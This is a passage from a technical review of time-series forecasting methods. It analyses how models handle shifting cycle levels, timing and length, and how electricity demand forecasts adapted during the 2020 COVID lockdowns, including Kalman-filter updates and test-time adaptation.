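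RevIN can follow any change in level or size that appears in the window, but it assumes that both stay the same after the window ends. Two other methods forecast the statistics themselves. SAN (2023) cuts the window into slices and uses a small network to predict the mean and standard deviation of future slices from those of past ones. DDN (2024) tracks changing statistics separately for slow and fast movements. Zhou and colleagues compared all of these with PAMod on two backbones, again using average MSE.

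| Dataset and backbone | RevIN | SAN | DDN | PAMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, Autoformer | 0.291 | 0.305 | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| Weather, SparseTSF | 0.266 | 0.264 | 0.260 | 0.251 |
| Electricity, Autoformer | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| Electricity, SparseTSF | 0.217 | 0.208 | 0.201 | 0.167 |

PAMod has the lowest error in every row, but its lead over DDN is 2% to 3% in three rows and 17% in the last. Unlike Autoformer, SparseTSF receives no timestamps, so the 17% lead probably comes more from the weekly cycle than from better handling of changing levels.

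A similar caution applies to PAMod's largest gain as an add-on, a 42% reduction in DLinear's error on ETTh2 at 720 hours, because DLinear has no instance normalisation. In Toner and Darlow's experiments, instance normalisation alone more than halved a linear model's error in the same setting. PAMod reduced the error in that setting by 3% for PatchTST and 4% for iTransformer, which already normalise their input.

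Two recent add-ons address distribution shift without a fixed cycle length. APT (Affine Prototype-Timestamp, 2025) uses learned prototypes to derive a scale and an offset from the timestamp, and applies both alongside an ordinary normalisation method. TIFO (Time-Invariant Frequency Operator, 2026) learns from the whole training set which frequencies are stable, then gives their Fourier coefficients more weight and damps the others.

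APT and TIFO both learn their corrections from the training period, so neither fully handles a shift that begins later. If the rush hour shrinks permanently, APT would produce the same scale and offset as before because the timestamps stay the same. TIFO might be less affected by changes at frequencies that were already unstable, but it would have learned to rely on the daily frequency.

To follow such a change, a model has to update its estimate for the affected phase from new readings, as Holt–Winters does. This also takes time. If the model corrects a tenth of the remaining error each day, its estimate is still off by half of the change after about a week, and by a tenth after three weeks.

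## Varying cycle length and timing in CAMP, PHAT and POEM

A phase lookup finds the right entry only while the cycle stays aligned with clock time. If the evening peak comes two hours late, CycleNet and PAMod still look up the value for the usual time. The resulting error depends on the size of the delay and the shape of the cycle.

### The cost of a timing error

Suppose a series is a pure sine wave of amplitude A, and a forecast has the right size and length but is out of step by an angle δ. Averaged over a whole cycle, its squared error is

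A²(1 − cos δ)

because the two waves contribute A²/2 each and their product subtracts A²·cos δ. Forecasting the mean at every step gives an error of A²/2. The out-of-step wave is therefore worse than no cycle at all once δ passes 60°, a sixth of a cycle. In a daily cycle that is four hours. At twelve hours the forecast peaks fall on the real troughs and the error is 2A², four times that of the mean.

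The same delay shifts the phase by a larger angle in the shorter waves of a daily pattern, such as the 12-hour wave in a series with two daily peaks.

| Length of the wave | Error after a one-hour shift, as a share of the wave's variance | Shift beyond which the mean is the better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 7% | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 27% | 2 hours |
| 8 hours | 59% | 80 minutes |
| 6 hours | 100% | 1 hour |

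Daylight saving causes such a one-hour shift overnight. If a model computes phases from universal time, a cycle learned in winter is an hour late all summer. If the training data cover both seasons, the learned cycle is about half an hour off all year, which reduces the error in the 24-hour wave to under 2%. Computing phases from local time avoids the error for human activity, but solar generation needs universal time because clock changes don't affect it.

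An error in the cycle length accumulates. If the true length is 24.1 hours and the model assumes 24, the forecast slips by another 0.1 hours each cycle and reaches the four-hour limit after 40 cycles. In practice, training would flatten a learned table long before its forecasts could slip that far. Over the 360 training days of ETTh1, a 24.1-hour cycle slips by one and a half cycles relative to a 24-row table. Each row then averages readings from all parts of the cycle, so the table keeps only about a fifth of the wave's amplitude and the backbone has to forecast the rest.

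The backbone can also correct a timing error that is visible in its input. Subtracting an out-of-step wave leaves the residual

A·sin(θ + δ) − A·sin θ = 2A·sin(δ/2)·cos(θ + δ/2)

which is another wave of the same length. For a one-hour error in a daily cycle, its amplitude is 0.26A. A linear layer with four days of hourly data can copy this wave from the day before, so CycleNet should recover from most of a clock change within four days. It has no such remedy if the change falls inside the forecast period, or if the window covers only eight hours, as in the PEMS data.

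### CAMP finds its frequencies in each window

Choi, Yalavarthi and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *CAMP*, keep the subtraction and addition of residual cycle forecasting but replace the table and its preset W. CAMP generates a cycle for each window:

1. Normalise the window, compute the Fourier transform of every channel and average the strengths over the channels.
2. Keep the K strongest frequencies other than zero. Frequency i completes i turns in the window, so its cycle length is L/i.
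3. Count time steps from the start of the window. For each step t and each selected i, compute sin(2πit/L) and cos(2πit/L). A small network, the same for all windows, turns these 2K numbers into one cycle value s(t) for each channel.
4. Subtract s(0) to s(L − 1) from the window, forecast the residual, and add s(L) to s(L + H − 1) to the forecast.

Each channel also has two trainable factors between 0 and 1, one to scale the past cycle and one for the future cycle. The backbone uses a wavelet transform to split the residual into slow and fast movements, then cuts these into short segments. In one of the streams, it repeatedly mixes early segments with their neighbours but leaves the latest segment unmixed, so the most recent information reaches the output directly.

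CAMP can select cycle lengths only up to L, the length of the input window. Every selected frequency completes a whole number of periods in L steps, so s(t + L) = s(t), and the future cycle is a copy of the past one apart from the scaling. For example, after a 96-hour window from Tuesday to Friday, CAMP uses the cycle it generated for Tuesday as the cycle for Saturday, apart from the scaling.

The copy stays in step only if the window contains a whole number of cycles. Choi and colleagues choose the window length L from 96, 336 and 512 steps. In hourly data, 336 steps are exactly two weeks, but 512 steps are 21 days and 8 hours, so a daily cycle copied 512 hours forward is eight hours out of step, twice the four-hour limit. In quarter-hourly data, 336 steps are three and a half days, so a copied daily cycle is half a day out of step.

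The same arithmetic casts doubt on the paper's reason for choosing frequencies window by window. Choi and colleagues plot the typical dominant cycle length against window length, and find that it changes substantially on ETTm1 and Weather but stays near 24 on ETTh1. A perfectly constant daily cycle would produce a similar plot, because a Fourier transform can only pick out cycle lengths that divide the window evenly. With 336 input steps, it can pick out ETTh1's 24-step daily cycle but not ETTm1's 96-step one.

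A more basic problem is that the network that generates CAMP's cycle receives the selected frequencies but not the phases or amplitudes that the Fourier transform measured, so the cycle may not line up with the data. Suppose hourly demand peaks at 6 p.m. every day. A window that starts at midnight has its first peak at step 18, and one that starts at noon has it at step 6. If CAMP selects the same frequencies in the same order for both windows, it subtracts the same cycle from both. A cycle that fits the first window is half a period out of phase with the second, so subtracting it there would double the wave instead of removing it.

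Training windows start at every hour of the day, so least squares would not favour either alignment. With a linear backbone A, the forecast would be Ax + (c_pred − A·c_hist), where c_hist and c_pred are the past and future cycles. The term in brackets is the same for all windows with the same selected frequencies. A daily wave averages to zero over all starting hours, so this term cannot supply it. CAMP's backbone is nonlinear and may use the generated cycle in other ways. The selected frequencies may also give some information about the date, since a window that includes a weekend varies more slowly. Still, unlike CycleNet's table, the module does not supply the usual value for a given hour.

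CAMP nevertheless has low errors. The table gives average MSE, using the best window length for each model, dataset and horizon. The last three columns come from versions of CAMP that Choi and colleagues tuned separately.

| Dataset | CAMP | Best other model | With CycleNet's cycle instead | Without any cycle | Without wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.397 | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.406 |
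| ETTh2 | 0.309 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.320 | 0.328 |
| ETTm1 | 0.343 | 0.344 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.350 |
| ETTm2 | 0.251 | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Electricity | 0.154 | 0.157 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.168 |
| Traffic | 0.405 | 0.392 | 0.432 | 0.425 | 0.432 |
| Weather | 0.219 | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.224 |

CAMP has the lowest error on six of the seven datasets. On Traffic, its error is higher than that of SRSNet (a 2025 model that selects and rearranges segments of the window), PatchTST and iTransformer. Removing the generated cycle raises CAMP's error by 2% to 6%, which would leave it with the lowest error only on ETTh2.

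However, the ablation results are suspiciously similar. On ETTh1, three different changes all give an error of 0.406, and on most datasets it matters little which part is removed. The results would look much the same if the full model had been tuned slightly more than its variants. CycleNet's table also helps little in this setting, which fits the earlier finding that a learned cycle loses most of its value when the window covers two weeks.

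Choi and colleagues also added the cycle generator to CycleNet/MLP with 336 steps of input. The MSE fell by 2.4% on ETTm1 and Traffic and by 1.3% on Weather. These gains suggest that the generator is somewhat useful outside CAMP, but they don't show that it tracks a changing cycle.

The PEMS data are a harder test, with only eight hours of input. CAMP has the lowest MSE in 10 of 16 settings, including all four datasets at 12 steps ahead, but iTransformer and SCINet, a convolutional network, are often better at longer horizons. On PEMS03, CAMP's average MSE is about 0.117, nearly the same as CycleNet/MLP's 0.118, although CAMP combines channels and CycleNet does not. TQNet and PAMod, which take the time of day from the clock, score 0.097 and 0.091.

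### PHAT groups channels by cycle length

CAMP selects one set of frequencies for all channels, but in some datasets the channels differ too much for that. *PHAT* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plots autocorrelations for ZafNoo, a dataset of half-hourly sap-flow measurements from trees, in which three channels each have a different cycle length. One of the ETTh1 channels it plots has no significant cycle.

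PHAT detects the strongest cycle lengths of each channel with a Fourier transform and puts channels with the same length into one group, called a bucket. A channel with two strong cycles belongs to two buckets, and channels without a clear cycle go into a bucket of their own. Within each bucket, the model works as follows:

1. A linear layer stretches or shrinks each channel's window to the length of the horizon.
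2. The model folds the result by the bucket's cycle length, with one row for each phase and one column for each repetition, and combines the channels of the bucket.
3. Attention runs in two directions, between repetitions of the same phase and between phases of the same repetition.
4. The model unfolds the result. If a channel belongs to several buckets, it averages their forecasts, giving more weight to stronger cycles.

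Channels in different buckets never exchange information. The folded array contains the actual readings rather than a generated cycle like CAMP's, so it preserves the timing of the peaks.

Ma and colleagues also change the attention between phases. Ordinary attention weights are positive, so attention can average readings but cannot subtract one from another. PHAT computes two sets of positive weights and subtracts a fraction of the second set from the first. It steers the positive weights towards nearby phases and the negative ones towards distant phases. Distance is measured around the cycle, so 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. are two hours apart. Adding negative weights lowers the MSE from 0.363 to 0.361 on ETTh1 at 96 steps, and from 1.485 to 1.318 on ILI, a small weekly dataset on influenza-like illness.

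PHAT describes cycle lengths as changing over time, but its buckets probably can't adapt to such changes. Each bucket has weights trained for its member channels, and these weights would no longer apply if the membership changed from one window to the next.

PHAT has the best score on 71 of 96 measures across 14 datasets when the window length is chosen separately for each model. The datasets do not include Electricity, Traffic or Solar-Energy. Some of PHAT's largest leads are on data without a stable cycle, such as NASDAQ share prices, so good handling of cycle lengths cannot explain those leads. On ZafNoo, the dataset used to motivate PHAT's design, at least one other model has a lower MSE at every horizon.

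PHAT's lead also shrinks when all models use the same input window. At a horizon of 36 steps, its MSE on NASDAQ is 12% below the next-best model's with tuned windows, but less than 1% below with a fixed window of 24 steps. On ILI, a 13% lead becomes a 2% deficit against TimeMixer. On ETTh1, with 96 steps of input and output, PHAT's MSE is 0.375. Ma and colleagues report 0.400 for CycleNet, but Lin and colleagues obtained 0.377 with CycleNet/Linear in the same setting.

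To test a changing cycle length, Ma and colleagues built an artificial series from alternating quarters of ETTh1, where a day has 24 steps, and ETTm1, where it has 96. The average MAE was 0.243 for PHAT, 0.310 for CycleNet, 0.339 for SparseTSF and 0.376 for TimesNet. However, a quarter of ETTm1 has four times as many rows as a quarter of ETTh1, so the final piece makes up 40% of the series. Since researchers normally test on the last 20%, the cycle length would be 96 throughout the test period. The experiment would then measure how well a model copes with mixed training data, not how well it adapts to a change in cycle length.

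The bucket ablation has a similar weakness. Removing the buckets clearly increases the error, and Ma and colleagues conclude that mixing channels with different cycles does harm. But their variant without buckets treats every channel separately, so it doesn't mix them. Putting all channels into a single bucket would have tested the claim.

### Separate daily and weekly branches in FreqCycle

CycleNet covers the daily and weekly cycles of electricity demand with one weekly table, so each entry has fewer repetitions in the data than it would in a daily table. For quarter-hourly data, the weekly table needs 672 rows, while a daily one needs 96.

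*FreqCycle* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from CycleNet's table with a preset W and makes two changes. It multiplies the Fourier coefficients of the future cycle by trained weights, which lets it smooth the cycle before adding it back. To forecast the residual, it transforms short segments of the window separately and combines them with trained weights, which gives fast fluctuations more influence.

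An extended version, MFreqCycle, has one branch for the daily cycle and one for the weekly cycle. The weekly branch takes at least a full week of input and shortens it by averaging neighbouring readings. A linear layer then restores the forecast to full length. The weekly branch can therefore represent low Sunday values without storing a value for every quarter of an hour. But averaging loses detail and may blur a weekend morning that differs from a weekday morning in shape as well as level. The final forecast is a weighted average of the two branches' forecasts, with the weights learned in training.

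With 96 steps of input, the basic FreqCycle has an average MSE of 0.448 on Traffic, against 0.485 for CycleNet/Linear. CycleNet/MLP, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of their comparison, scores 0.472 on Traffic and matches FreqCycle's average MSEs on Electricity (0.168) and Weather (0.243). In an ablation at 96 steps ahead, the cycle also accounts for most of the benefit on Traffic. Removing it raises the MSE from 0.438 to 0.501, while replacing the residual forecaster with an ordinary MLP raises the MSE only to 0.444.

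Zhang and colleagues tested the two-branch version only on ETTh2 and ETTm2.

| Dataset | FreqCycle, 96 steps | MFreqCycle, one week | CycleNet, one week | FITS, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.371 | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| ETTm2 | 0.263 | 0.167 | 0.262 | 0.250 |

MSE reductions of 35% and 37% are far outside the usual range for these datasets. CAMP, with up to 512 steps of input, reaches 0.309 and 0.251. It is also unclear why separating daily and weekly cycles should help so much here, since both datasets have weak cycles and Ma and colleagues found no clear periodicity in ETTh2. The MAE on ETTm2 falls by only 10%, whereas a 37% fall in MSE would have meant a 20% fall in MAE if every error had shrunk in proportion. A difference in scaling or in the test windows could be responsible, and the result needs to be reproduced independently. Electricity and Traffic would be natural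 datasets for further tests because they have strong daily and weekly cycles.

### POEM rotates features to correct the timing

CAMP and PHAT look for different cycle lengths but treat each length as constant within a window. *POEM* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses cycles that speed up, slow down or shift. Its examples are a heartbeat, which quickens with exercise, and an evening rush hour that comes slightly later in summer.

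POEM still needs a preset cycle length P for each dataset. It cuts the input into short overlapping pieces, and a small network estimates two numbers for each piece and channel, an offset θ and a speed v. A speed of 1 means that the cycle advances at its normal rate. The correction angle is

ψ(t) = θ + (2π/P)·(τ + v·(t − t₀) − t)

where t₀ is the start of the piece and τ is the progress of the cycle up to that point. If v is always 1, the bracket is zero and only the offset remains. If a 24-hour cycle runs at a speed of 1.05 for a day, it gains 1.2 hours, and the angle grows by 18°. POEM averages the angles where pieces overlap and joins them into one continuous curve Φ(t).

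The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Turn each reading and its surroundings into a list of features and arrange these in pairs.
2. Treat each pair as a point in a plane and rotate it by −Φ(t).
3. Forecast the rotated features with a small MLP.
4. Predict how Φ will continue, rotate the forecast features by the predicted angle, and convert them into readings.

For example, suppose a pair of features goes around a circle once a day and should be at 90° at 6 a.m. If the cycle runs 18° ahead, the pair is at 108° at that time, and rotating it by −18° returns it to 90°. After the correction, the MLP's input has the same phase at a given time every day.

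POEM continues the curve by comparing future timestamps with those in the window and averaging the changes in Φ at similar times. It can therefore repeat a change in speed that happens every evening, but it can't predict a clock change next week because the window contains nothing like it.

POEM rotates all pairs by the same angle, so the rotation corrects a delay exactly only for features that go around once per cycle. A shift of 1.2 hours moves a 24-hour wave by 18° but a 12-hour wave by 36°. The network may learn features that suit the rotation, but POEM learns the angles only through the forecast error, so nothing in training forces them to match real delays.

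Zhu and colleagues tested POEM on nine datasets, using 96 steps of input for all but NN5, which used 36. NN5 contains daily withdrawals from cash machines, and US Birth contains daily numbers of births. The table gives average MSE.

| Dataset | POEM | CycleNet | PhaseFormer | Best model other than POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.422 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.434 (CycleNet, PhaseFormer) |
| ETTh2 | 0.375 | 0.385 | 0.382 | 0.376 (SRSNet) |
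| ETTm1 | 0.371 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.380 (TimeBridge) |
| ETTm2 | 0.274 | 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.275 (CycleNet) |
| Weather | 0.240 | 0.254 | 0.262 | 0.240 (PMDformer) |
| Exchange | 0.349 | 0.373 | 0.363 | 0.336 (DLinear) |
| NN5 | 0.741 | 0.763 | 0.971 | 0.731 (TimeBridge) |
| US Birth | 0.301 | 0.369 | 0.574 | 0.233 (TimeMixer) |
| ZafNoo | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.583 | 0.499 (PMDformer) |

POEM has the lowest error on the four ETT datasets and ties for the lowest on Weather. Its error is higher than DLinear's on Exchange, which has hardly any cycle, and much higher than TimeMixer's on US Birth. Its reported average MSE is 11.9% below that of PMDformer, a 2026 Transformer, but most of this gap comes from Exchange and US Birth, where PMDformer does badly. On the other seven datasets, the average reduction is 2.7%. All results come from a single random seed.

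PhaseFormer also organises its forecast by phase, but Zhu and colleagues describe its phase windows as discrete and based on a stable overall cycle. Its MSE is higher than POEM's on all nine datasets. The short input probably puts PhaseFormer at a disadvantage, since its strong result on Traffic used 720 input steps.

The ablations show that the rotation helps, but the pattern is odd for a method against drifting cycles.

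| Version of POEM | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | US Birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.422 | 0.371 | 0.301 |
| No rotation | 0.451 | 0.380 | 0.399 |
| Scaling and shifting by phase instead of rotation | 0.435 | 0.381 | 0.460 |
| Future angles predicted without timestamps | 0.457 | 0.378 | 0.435 |
| No estimate of offset and speed; angle changes predicted directly | 0.710 | 0.422 | 1.499 |

The rotation reduces the error most on US Birth, by 25%. Fewer babies are born at weekends, but this weekly cycle cannot drift because every week has seven days, so POEM's gain there must come from something other than correcting drift. Timestamps are a likely source, since predicting the future angles without them raises the error to 0.435, which is higher than the error without the rotation. The last row also suggests that a poor estimate of the timing is much worse than no estimate. The test data include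 neither heart rates nor road traffic, the paper's own examples of drift.

### Oscillatory-state alignment

*Adaptive Oscillatory-State Alignment for Time Series Forecasting*, from June 2026, does not use a cycle length. Its model, AOSNet, uses the Hilbert transform, which shifts every wave in a series by a quarter of a cycle. The original value and the shifted one define a point in a plane. The point's distance from the centre gives the current size of the oscillation, its angle gives the phase, and the change in angle per step gives the speed.

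AOSNet computes these quantities for the window x and for a trained reference series p of the same length. A small network compares them and chooses a weight G between 0 and 1 for each step and channel, and the model forecasts from

x̃ = (1 − G)·x + G·p

The reference is the same for every window, whatever the time of day, and the formula cannot move it earlier or later. If the observed wave is at its peak of +1 where the reference is at −1, a weight of 0.5 gives 0 instead of shifting the peak. The "alignment" is therefore a selective mixture, which helps only where the reference fits or where the network learns to give it no weight.

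With 96 input steps, AOSNet's average MSE is 5% lower than TQNet's on ETTh2 and 3% lower on Electricity, where AOSNet scores 0.159. The Electricity result is surprising because AOSNet receives only four days of readings and no information about the day of the week. However, it combines readings from all 321 customers, and their joint behaviour may reveal which day it is. On Solar-Energy, AOSNet's MSE is 0.222, worse than TQNet's 0.198 and CycleNet's 0.210.

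The paper's artificial series are the most direct test of drifting timing in these studies. AOSNet's lead on them was largest when size, timing and length all varied. The basic cycle has 24 steps, but CycleNet's error hardly depended on whether its cycle length was set to 12, 24, 36 or 48. The paper concludes from this that the fixed cycle itself is at fault. A simpler explanation is that, as on ETTh1, the window contains four full cycles and the backbone hardly needs the table. TQNet's error did depend on the setting, with an MSE of 0.019 at the correct length and 0.022 at 36 when the timing varied.

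On real benchmark data, models that let cycle timing vary have no general advantage over PAMod, which keeps it fixed. The table gives average MSE with 96 input steps, using the better version of CycleNet for each dataset.

| Dataset | CycleNet | PAMod | FreqCycle | POEM | AOSNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.432 | 0.413 | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| ETTh2 | 0.383 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.375 | 0.360 |
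| ETTm1 | 0.379 | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.371 | 0.377 |
| ETTm2 | 0.266 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.274 | 0.269 |
| Weather | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.243 | 0.240 | 0.235 |

The daily cycles in these datasets follow the sun or the working day, so their length never changes and their timing moves by at most an hour or two over the year. The error formula gives an error of only 7% of the variance for a one-hour shift in a smooth daily wave, and the backbone can correct part of that error from the window. Heart recordings would be a much harder test because the length of a beat changes within minutes.

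## Electricity demand during the 2020 lockdowns

In March 2020, governments across Europe closed workplaces and told people to stay at home, and within days the weekly cycle of electricity demand changed shape. The cycle still lasted 168 hours, so adjusting a model's cycle length would not have captured the change.

Full lockdowns cut weather-corrected daily electricity demand by at least 15% in France, Spain and the United Kingdom and by over 25% in Italy, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2020* (2020). Shops, offices and factories used less, while households in some European countries used up to 40% more than a year earlier. Because homes and workplaces need power at different hours, the pattern of demand over the day changed as well as the total.

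Because electricity demand falls every spring, Narajewski and Ziel (2020), in *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns*, used a model to isolate the effect of the lockdowns. They fitted it to hourly demand in five countries from 2016 to mid-April 2020, allowing for breaks after 1 March 2020 in the overall level and in the daily and weekly profiles, and then simulated demand with and without the breaks. In Italy, in the week of 30 March, the morning peak flattened, while the evening peak remained and became the highest part of every day. Demand on Saturdays and Sundays became more alike. At 7 a.m. on a normal Sunday, Italian demand is about 10% above its night-time level, but under lockdown it had not yet begun to rise. Demand in France, Spain and Poland changed in similar ways. In Germany, the level fell but the weekly shape stayed almost the same.

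Instance normalisation can handle Germany's kind of change but not Italy's. Suppose demand is normally 60 in the morning, 60 in the evening and 30 at night, and falls to 45, 54 and 27. Normalisation adjusts to the new mean of 42 and standard deviation of 11.2, but the old shape still gives a forecast of 50 for both morning and evening, which is 5 too high in the morning and 4 too low in the evening. As with a clock change, CycleNet's backbone can correct such errors only once they appear in its window.

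### French forecasts before and after the break

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied generalised additive models (GAMs), the kind that EDF, the main French electricity supplier, uses for its forecasts. A GAM adds up separate effects, here for the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. Obst et al. fitted one GAM for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of actual demand.

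| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, never updated | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, told when the lockdown began | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM fine-tuned on recent data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM adjusted using Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| GAM that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
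| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The GAM's error more than tripled in the first month, even though its inputs included the previous day's demand. It had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, such as the jump from Sunday to Monday, and these patterns no longer held. Fine-tuning noticeably changed only the coefficients on past demand. Those for working days fell, Monday's the most, and Saturday's rose.

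The best updated GAM removed about 60% of the increase in error in the first month and nearly 90% in the following seven weeks. These figures are slightly favourable to all the methods, because the inputs were observed temperatures, which a real forecaster would not have had.

Weekday profiles had come to resemble Saturday profiles, but treating every day as a Saturday produced forecasts that were too low and therefore worse than the unadjusted GAM's. These forecasts still helped the combination by offsetting the other methods' overestimates. Without them, the combination's first-month error would have been 3.01%.

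Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues also transferred the changes in an Italian model to the French one. On the first two days, this reduced the root mean squared error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the Kalman filter with the known start date. Later, the Italian adjustment made the forecasts worse because demand recovered faster in Italy than in France.

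### One update of the Kalman filter

The filter leaves the fitted effects alone and changes only the coefficients that multiply them, ten for each half-hour of the day. Let f be the list of effects on a given day, with a 1 for the constant, and θ the list of coefficients. The filter assumes that

y = θᵀf + noise with variance σ²

and that θ takes a small random step each day, with covariance matrix Q. A second matrix, P, describes the current uncertainty about θ. After each day's reading y, the update is

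K = Pf/(fᵀPf + σ²)

θ ← θ + K·(y − θᵀf)

P ← P − K·fᵀP + Q

K determines how much the forecast error changes each coefficient. It is large when the coefficients are uncertain and small when the readings are noisy.

Suppose a model of demand at 8 a.m. has two effects, a constant of 60 gigawatts and a working-day effect of 5 gigawatts, which it adds on working days and subtracts at weekends. It forecasts 65 gigawatts for a working day and 55 for a weekend day. On the first Monday of lockdown, actual demand is 56, so the error is −9. Let σ² = 1.

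After years of stable data, the filter's estimated uncertainty is small. For example, P might have 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both entries of K are then 0.01/1.02, or about 0.01, and the coefficients fall to 59.9 and 4.9. The forecast for Tuesday is still 64.8.

Obst and colleagues solved this by increasing the uncertainty once, at the start of the lockdown, by adding 1 to each diagonal entry of P. Both entries of K then become 1.01/3.02 = 0.33, and the coefficients fall to 57.0 and 2.0. After this single reading, the forecast for Tuesday drops to 59.0, two-thirds of the way to the new level, while the weekend forecast stays at 55. If Q is negligible, both entries of K are only 0.20 at the next update, because P has shrunk again.

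This approach relies on someone entering the time of the break into the filter. That was easy for a lockdown announced on television, but a factory closure may go unnoticed for weeks.

### The post-COVID forecasting competition

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to forecast electricity demand in one unnamed city. Each day for 30 days, teams forecast hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead, then received the latest actual readings. The test data came from January and February 2021. Twenty teams finished, but only nine clearly beat a benchmark that copied the most recent complete day of the same type. The top five teams' errors were 20% to 30% lower than the benchmark's. Every team whose methods the organisers summarised retrained or updated its models with recent data.

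The winners describe their approach in de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They updated several models with Kalman filters and combined the forecasts, giving more weight to models that had recently done well. The table shows the mean absolute error in megawatts (MW) for a city with an average demand of 1,100 MW. All versions include a simple correction based on the latest day's errors.

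| Model | Not updated, Jan–Feb 2020 | Not updated, Jan–Feb 2021 | Best Kalman version, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression on past demand | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| GAM | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Small neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.3 |

Updating halved the error of the linear regression in 2021. It barely helped the autoregression, which forecasts from recent demand alone and so follows a change without new coefficients. The autoregression's error also fell by nearly half between the two winters, so the 2021 test period must have been much easier. Comparing the first two columns therefore doesn't show how much the pandemic hurt accuracy. The competition is good evidence for updating in unsettled times, but it did not test the first days of a shock, because the teams already had ten months of pandemic data to learn from by the 2021 test period.

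De Vilmarest and Goude also tried a filter that estimates σ² and the size of the daily steps from the data, so nobody has to specify a break. With linear regression, its error was 11.5 megawatts, almost as low as that of the best hand-chosen setting.

### Holidays and overreaction

A holiday can make forecasts for the following week less accurate. During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude noticed that their model had overestimated demand on 5 February in each of the previous three years, perhaps because of a local holiday. They lowered their forecast for that date by up to 3.8%. A week later, they corrected the recorded demand for 5 February because their models used demand from a week earlier as an input.

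If demand on a holiday is 4% below normal, a model that gives last week's reading a weight of one half will forecast 2% too low for the same day next week. A seasonal pattern that absorbs a third of each error, roughly as in Chatfield's Holt–Winters fits, will be 1.3% too low. In a fixed average over 110 weeks, the same holiday shifts the value by less than 0.04%. Because single weeks have so little effect on it, a frozen cycle table handles holidays in the training data well, but it also fails to adjust when a lockdown changes demand.

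After a single day, a lockdown and a public holiday can look identical in the readings. The simplest precaution is to use a calendar to exclude known holidays from the updates, but noise is harder to exclude. The winners kept changing their method during the contest, at one point switching to the single model that had done best in the previous week. Their final error was 10.84 megawatts, and they calculate that it would have been 10.51 if they had kept their first strategy.

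The lockdown was a passing event, and a model that adapts to such an event also has to adapt back afterwards. French electricity consumption over the whole of 2020 was only 3.5% lower than in 2019 after weather correction, according to the grid operator RTE's *Bilan électrique français 2020* (2021). *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models*, a later French study, treats the second and third lockdowns as normal periods because only the first strongly changed consumption.

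### When the outcome takes 30 days

These methods used daily feedback, but the full outcome of a 720-hour forecast takes 30 days to arrive. For a forecast issued at the start of 17 March 2020, when the French lockdown began, the full outcome would have been known on 16 April. A model updated with that outcome could then have issued a new 30-day forecast, but this would have run to 16 May, past the end of the lockdown on 11 May.

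Forecasts issued before the break finish sooner, but training on them can introduce a false pattern. A forecast issued on 1 March covers 16 normal days followed by 14 days of lockdown. A model trained on that example could learn that demand drops in the third week of a forecast.

Test-time adaptation is the machine-learning term for updating a model, or a small add-on to it, while it is in use. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, introduced a method called TAFAS that does not wait for the full outcome. As Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, it works in four steps:

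1. Keep the trained forecaster frozen and place small adjustable modules before and after it.
2. Group consecutive forecasts into batches, with a batch length based on the cycle found in the data. Wait until the first part of the first forecast has come true, typically 24 or 96 steps.
3. Adjust the modules to reduce the error on this part and on the latest batch whose outcomes are complete.
4. Forecast the remaining steps again with the adjusted modules.

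With a 720-hour horizon, 24 hourly readings make up about 3% of the values to be forecast and cover only one day of the week. If that day is a holiday, the modules adjust to holiday demand.

Wang and colleagues also object that once the first readings are available for training, they are available as input too, so the frozen model could simply make a new forecast. They compared the two options over the steps that both forecasts cover, and the frozen model's latest forecast was generally more accurate than TAFAS's revision of the first forecast. They therefore recommend training only on complete outcomes.

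### How much adaptation gains under a realistic delay

In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) tested TAFAS and three later methods, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA. Until a forecast's whole horizon had passed, a method could learn only from the part already observed. PETSA, introduced in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), uses smaller modules than TAFAS. COSA corrects only the output, and DynaTTA varies the strength of its updates with the measured shift in the data.

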